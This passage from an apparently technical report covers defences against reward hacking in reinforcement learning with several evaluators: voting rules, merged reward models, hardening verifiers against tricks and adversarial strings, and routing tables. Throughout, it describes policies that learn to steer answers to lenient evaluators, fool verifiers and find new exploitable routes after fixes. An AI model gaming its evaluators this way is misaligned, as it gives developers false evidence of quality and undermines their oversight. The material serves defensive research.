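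| Rule | Right answers accepted, independent errors | Right answers accepted, correlated errors | Wrong answers accepted, independent errors | Wrong answers accepted, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one accepts | 99.9% | 96.0% | 27.1% | 20.4% |
| Majority accepts | 97.2% | 94.4% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| All accept (lowest score counts) | 72.9% | 79.6% | 0.1% | 4.0% |

When errors are correlated, the lowest-score rule lets through almost as many wrong answers as a majority vote but rejects far more right ones, so the majority vote is better in this example. Some researchers have tried to correct for correlation when they combine votes. Gupta and Joshi report that one such method beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but another study found that aggregation closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Neither group tested its method in reinforcement learning.

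An alternative that takes less computation is to merge several evaluators into one. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2025) trained a reward model with eight internal expert networks and a router, then averaged the experts' parameters into a single network. The merged model has no router and takes no more computation than an ordinary reward model. They compared it with groups of four reward models that used the average score, the lowest score, or an average that penalises disagreement. Using a larger reward model as the standard of quality, they found that the policy trained with the merged model scored higher than those trained with any of the groups.

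The merged reward model still allowed a small decline in quality late in training. It picked the answer people preferred only 58% to 61% of the time on two test sets, where guessing would score 50%. The experiments also used very small models, and the result may not hold for the much stronger reward models that large developers use.

### Hardening the weakest evaluator

If a pipeline has to keep a lenient evaluator, its developer can at least make that evaluator harder to fool. In Gujarat, repeat visits and pay for accuracy seem to have made auditors harder to fool. How easily a verifier is fooled depends more on the kind of model than on its size.

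Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of trick on a range of verifiers, using 471 mathematics problems. Verifiers that write out their reasoning were often easy to fool, and one small mathematics model accepted fake explanations 77.9% of the time. The larger version of xVerify, a discriminative verifier that gives its verdict directly, accepted each of the main kinds of trick no more than 1.1% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a trick more opportunity to mislead the verifier. Size offered less protection, since a general model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% of the tricks on average but a mathematics model of the same size accepted 12%.

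xVerify also held up in training, but it still makes ordinary mistakes. When Huang and colleagues gave the larger version answers that a rule-based program had not accepted, about 10% of those it passed were wrong, and it missed 22% of the right ones. A policy could therefore still gain by steering from a strict program to xVerify, even if it never learned to fool it.

Developers can also retrain an LLM judge on the tricks that work against it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. Across ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. But when the researchers searched again, they found new strings that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the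 time. Developers therefore need to repeat both the search and the retraining during a run.

Replacing the weak evaluator with a reliable one on only some training steps may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues used an exact verifier on every tenth step, policies that would have levelled off recovered after a delay. Preventing a complete collapse required the exact verifier on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

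### Choosing a measure

Removing the policy's influence over the choice of evaluator is the best first step, because it works however large the leniency gap is. Calibration and hardening need regular new measurements, so they are better suited to pipelines where the router has to read the answer.

| Pipeline | With little extra computation | With more computation | Main risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
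| The prompt shows which evaluator is suitable | Choose from the prompt and keep the choice for the whole conversation | Also have trusted evaluators recheck a random sample | The policy exploits the lenient evaluator on its own prompts |
| The suitable evaluator depends on the answer's format | Require one format and give other formats the lowest score | Run all the evaluators on every answer, or let a separate answer choose | Correct answers in unusual formats lose credit |
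| The router learns during training | Freeze it | Train it on trusted labels for randomly chosen outputs | The frozen router becomes outdated |
| A strict program comes first, then a language model | Use a discriminative verifier for the second look | Also use second looks to estimate the program's error rate | The policy learns to fool the second verifier |
| The first evaluator makes both kinds of error | Make its verdict final | Check every answer twice and settle disagreements with a third evaluator | The evaluators share blind spots |
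| Several LLM judges score open-ended work | Use one judge per prompt, chosen without reading the answers | Take a majority vote among judges from different developers | The judges make the same mistakes |
| People do some of the grading | Assign graders at random, with caps if some are specialists | Have graders score some of the same work and calibrate their scores | The shared sample is too small or not random |
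| An agent can resubmit rejected work | Return it to the same evaluator | Have several evaluators score every version | The agent learns that evaluator's weaknesses |

#### Checking for a new route

After a fix, the policy may find another route. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploitable pattern, their policies exploited others. The developer should therefore map the routes again, rerun the router on several answers to each prompt, and apply the detection tests to every evaluator, including those that looked harmless before.

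The check also needs to run long enough to detect other routes to a lenient evaluator. Suppose that leaving out the box had a gain of 0.24, and that writing longer answers sends those answers to a different lenient evaluator, with a gain of 0.10. Once the developer closes the first route, the second is the most rewarding one left. By the natural-gradient estimate with a step size of 0.1, long answers would take about 590 steps to go from 5% to 95% of outputs.

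After 100 steps, long answers would make up only 12.5% of the total, and the pass rate would have risen by less than one percentage point. A developer who watched only the reward would probably conclude that the fix had worked. But if the developer also sampled one answer to each of 300 fixed prompts, the number of long answers would rise from about 15 to about 37, enough to reveal the new route before it had much effect on training.
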